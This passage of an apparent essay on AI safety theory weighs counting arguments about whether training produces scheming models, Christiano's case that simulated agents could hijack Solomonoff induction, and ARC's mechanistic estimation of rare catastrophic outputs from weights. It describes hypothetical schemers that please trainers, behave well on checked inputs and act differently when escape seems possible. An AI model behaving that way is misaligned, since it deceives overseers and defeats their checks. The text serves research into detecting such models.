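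Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it treats all individual models as equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Even a huge imbalance might matter little. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals. A hundred extra steps would then overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million.

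He finds a vaguer version persuasive. He thinks many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and has had standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks.

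Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. For example, the addition network's training left out 8,939 sums, each with 113 possible answers, so 113^8,939 functions fit the training sums. That number has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of the functions is right everywhere, yet all five networks learned to add. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new examples, so networks can represent functions that don't generalise too.

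Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. Its answers depend on how people divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic problem, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Picking the chord's endpoints at random gives 1/3, picking a point along a radius gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

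Hubinger responded that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity and counting. Other commenters on their post explained the point by noting that many settings of the weights can produce the same simple function. A count of settings therefore gives a different answer from a count of functions. To see how, imagine that training picks a program by choosing 20 bits at random, and that simple programs ignore some of the bits. The figures are invented:

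| Program | Bits that must be right | Settings out of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule for adding | 5 | 32,768 |
| Memorised sums, with any answers to the rest | 12 | 256 |
| Honest model with exactly the right goal | 14 | 64 |
| Schemer with any goal and a 4-bit strategy | 10 | 1,024 |
| Schemer with any goal and a 9-bit strategy | 15 | 32 |

The 256 settings that memorise all give different functions, so a count of functions favours memorising by 256 to 1. A count of settings favours the general rule by 128 to 1, which matches what networks usually do. This answers the parody, but it doesn't prove that scheming is likely. In the last three rows, every model needs 6 bits for planning, and the right goal takes 8 more. A schemer saves those 8 bits but needs bits for a strategy of pleasing its trainers. The schemer is more probable than the honest model only if that strategy takes fewer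 than 8 bits.

Real training doesn't choose 20 random bits, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for a large network. Carlsmith guesses that the saving is small, because a capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, and an honest goal only has to point to one of them. He thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably outweighs the saving. Belrose doubts that networks' preference for simple functions has anything to do with program length.

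Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, and support this with two claims about networks. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. The second is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape. These claims are the right kind of evidence, but they don't justify so low a figure. A language model that writes out its reasoning can take many steps even if each forward pass is shallow. Language models also often have to respond very differently to small changes in a text, such as an added "not".

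Successful ordinary generalisation doesn't show that a model has the intended goal either. One commenter pointed out that moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to stop the agent from simply running right. But a reward-seeker or a competent schemer would also fetch the coin wherever its trainers put it.

The dispute is therefore about inductive bias. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this explicit by predicting a model's motivations from how far they lead to behaviour that training selects and how likely they were to begin with. Scheming and honesty can do equally well on the first factor, in which case the prediction depends on the second. A commenter on that post said counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in what networks tend to learn.

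Knowing the algorithmic form isn't enough to determine the bias, because the same architecture could have different biases when trained on different data. For example, Carlsmith thinks that training on shorter tasks might reduce the chance of scheming. People wouldn't need to read a particular model's weights to estimate that chance, but they would learn a lot about the bias by finding out what goals many trained models have, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do for reward-seeking.

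Belrose and Pope also doubt that finding an objective inside a model would reveal what the model will do. In their example, a hospital's system asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would be unlikely to choose blackmail, because nothing in the classifier's training would give that plan an extreme score. Predicting the system's behaviour would therefore require knowing the objective, which plans the language model proposes, and how the classifier scores unusual ones.

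### A predictor whose form is completely known

Belrose and Pope suspect that the literature on scheming grew out of an argument by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, about Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to predict a sequence of bits. It considers every program that a chosen general-purpose computer could run and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin L times. It discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts the next bit from the weighted outputs of the rest. No real computer can carry this out, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next bit. But the definition fits in a few lines and leaves nothing to be learned by gradient descent.

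Christiano argued that some of the programs might contain agents with aims of their own. A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve there. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was making important decisions by Solomonoff induction, they could pick a conspicuous place in their universe and display the data that the predictor had already seen. The program "simulate this universe and read what is written there" would then fit the data perfectly. The beings could then write something false when an important decision came up.

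An honest program would have to describe our universe and then locate the sensor that produced the data, which might take many bits. The simulated beings could work out for themselves which data were worth copying, so their program might be shorter. If the honest program took 500 bits and theirs took 490, theirs would have 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. More data wouldn't change that ratio as long as both programs kept predicting it correctly.

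One objection is that nobody has shown the beings' program would be shorter. The beings would have to identify the right predictor and data from inside their own universe, and groups with different aims might compete for the same influence. Another objection is that Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program takes to run. Dividing each program's weight by its number of steps would penalise a simulation of 2^200 steps as much as adding 200 bits to its length. But it would also penalise a simulation of our own universe, and leave most of the weight on quick, approximate predictors.

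Belrose and Pope object that neural networks look nothing like Solomonoff induction. They are right that the argument doesn't transfer directly, because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps and no room to simulate a universe. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that a search for the shortest program that solves a task might plausibly find an optimizer, but that this is less clear for realistic training. However, their own argument about selection by behaviour doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

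Christiano's argument is still useful as an extreme case of the difference between form and content. Two Solomonoff predictors can use the same equations but different general-purpose computers, which changes how long each program is. Carlsmith notes that people often ignore such differences because they are at most a constant, but that it's unclear when the constant matters. A shift of 20 bits would reverse the comparison between 490 and 500 bits. Even with the computer and data fixed, so that the definition determines every weight, nobody could work out which programs would dominate the vote.

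### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how likely that particular model is to do something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hopes to calculate this from the weights without waiting for a failure and without anyone understanding the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) writes the quantity as

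p = E[C(M(x))], for inputs x from a distribution D

M is the model, and C is a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to estimate p, the probability that M produces a catastrophic output on a random input, is to run M on many random inputs. But this will probably produce no failures if p is much smaller than one divided by the number of inputs.

The two-weight model from the white-box dispute shows how a calculation could do better than testing. Its output was a·x + b·z, with b left at 5 because z was always zero in training. Suppose z is 1 in one of every billion real inputs, and C flags any answer more than 4 too high. A tester would need about a billion inputs to expect one failure. A program can calculate p = 10⁻⁹ at once from b and the frequency of z = 1, and nobody has to know what z measures. But if the people who specified D thought z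 was always zero, the program would return p = 0. ARC would therefore also search for distributions that make failures more probable.

The savings can be much larger when a program uses more of the structure. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About 3 million samples would give rough estimates of the three probabilities, whose product is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that product directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

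ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated. A full explanation of it might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but another program could read it. People could then compute with the content without understanding it, which is a third option besides knowing only the form and understanding the content.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that such a calculation never has to do worse than sampling. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights, an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For any tolerance ε, G should take at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error should satisfy

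average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M_θ(c, x)]

Here M_θ combines the model and the detector, and E and Var are the mean and variance over random inputs x. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² samples, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The context c is a randomly chosen part of the input. Without c, π could simply contain the answer.

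The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't formally defined the word, but the main idea is that the estimator must never assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network has 2^20 possible inputs, the average output estimated from its explanation is 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the explanation gives no structural reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator would need that explanation to return 1. The rule is strict because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone checks.

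ARC's main success so far is with untrained networks. One step of its method, cumulant propagation, can be done by hand. Suppose a unit receives 3x₁ + 4x₂ and replaces negative totals with zero, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so we can calculate the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, without running the unit on any inputs. In later layers the values no longer follow a bell curve, and the method tracks the most important departures from it.

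ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, at a fixed depth, mechanistic estimation takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, it sometimes estimated rare-event probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30 per cent. However, it often took longer than sampling in practice, because ARC hadn't optimised the code for its hardware.

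These results support only part of the principle, because the weights were random. There was no learned structure to explain, and the estimator needed no π. The same is true of the problems in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained.

### From random networks to trained ones

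Training creates departures from the bell curve that the current method would miss, and ARC doesn't yet know how to describe them in general. An ARC researcher admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

Even complete access to the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from reading it than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical method could recover the structure from them. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Its researchers hope that building an explanation this way would take at most about as much computing power as training.

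They also need to describe the inputs that a model will receive. No one can deduce from the weights how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC would estimate this from samples. Training may have shaped the model to look good to its makers, but it hasn't shaped users' questions, so ARC considers samples safe here. Another problem is that a model more capable than the detector, C, might produce catastrophic outputs that C doesn't recognise. A very low estimate of p would then be accurate about how often C flags an output but would understate the danger.

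If all this worked, developers could train a model to lower its estimated p. Belrose's argument about gradient descent was strongest for harmful computations that affect outputs during training. Training on ARC's estimate would extend his argument to computations that never affect outputs during training, such as the one that uses b.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, divides the plan into two bets. He considers the first very likely, that every computational regularity has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity by gradient descent. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and thinks that if the plan fails, there is a good chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. The results for random networks are progress on a precise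 problem, but they provide little evidence about the second bet, which concerns structure that training creates.

The table compares what people need to know for each conclusion, starting with Mayer's depth limit, which passes the same-form test:

| Argument | Conclusion | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | The planner examines at most 11,110 sequences | Algorithmic form |
| Learned optimization | Training could produce a model with another goal | What the form can represent, and how the recipe selects weights |
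| Deceptive alignment | This model behaves well only to avoid modification | Its content: what it wants, and what it believes about training |
| Counting argument | Training will probably produce a schemer | The recipe's inductive bias |
| Christiano on Solomonoff induction | Simulated agents could control the predictions | The form, to show that such programs are included; their lengths compared with honest ones, to show that they would dominate |
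| ARC's estimate | This model will almost never cause a catastrophe | The weights, the structure added in training, the likely inputs and a reliable detector, but no human-readable account of the content |
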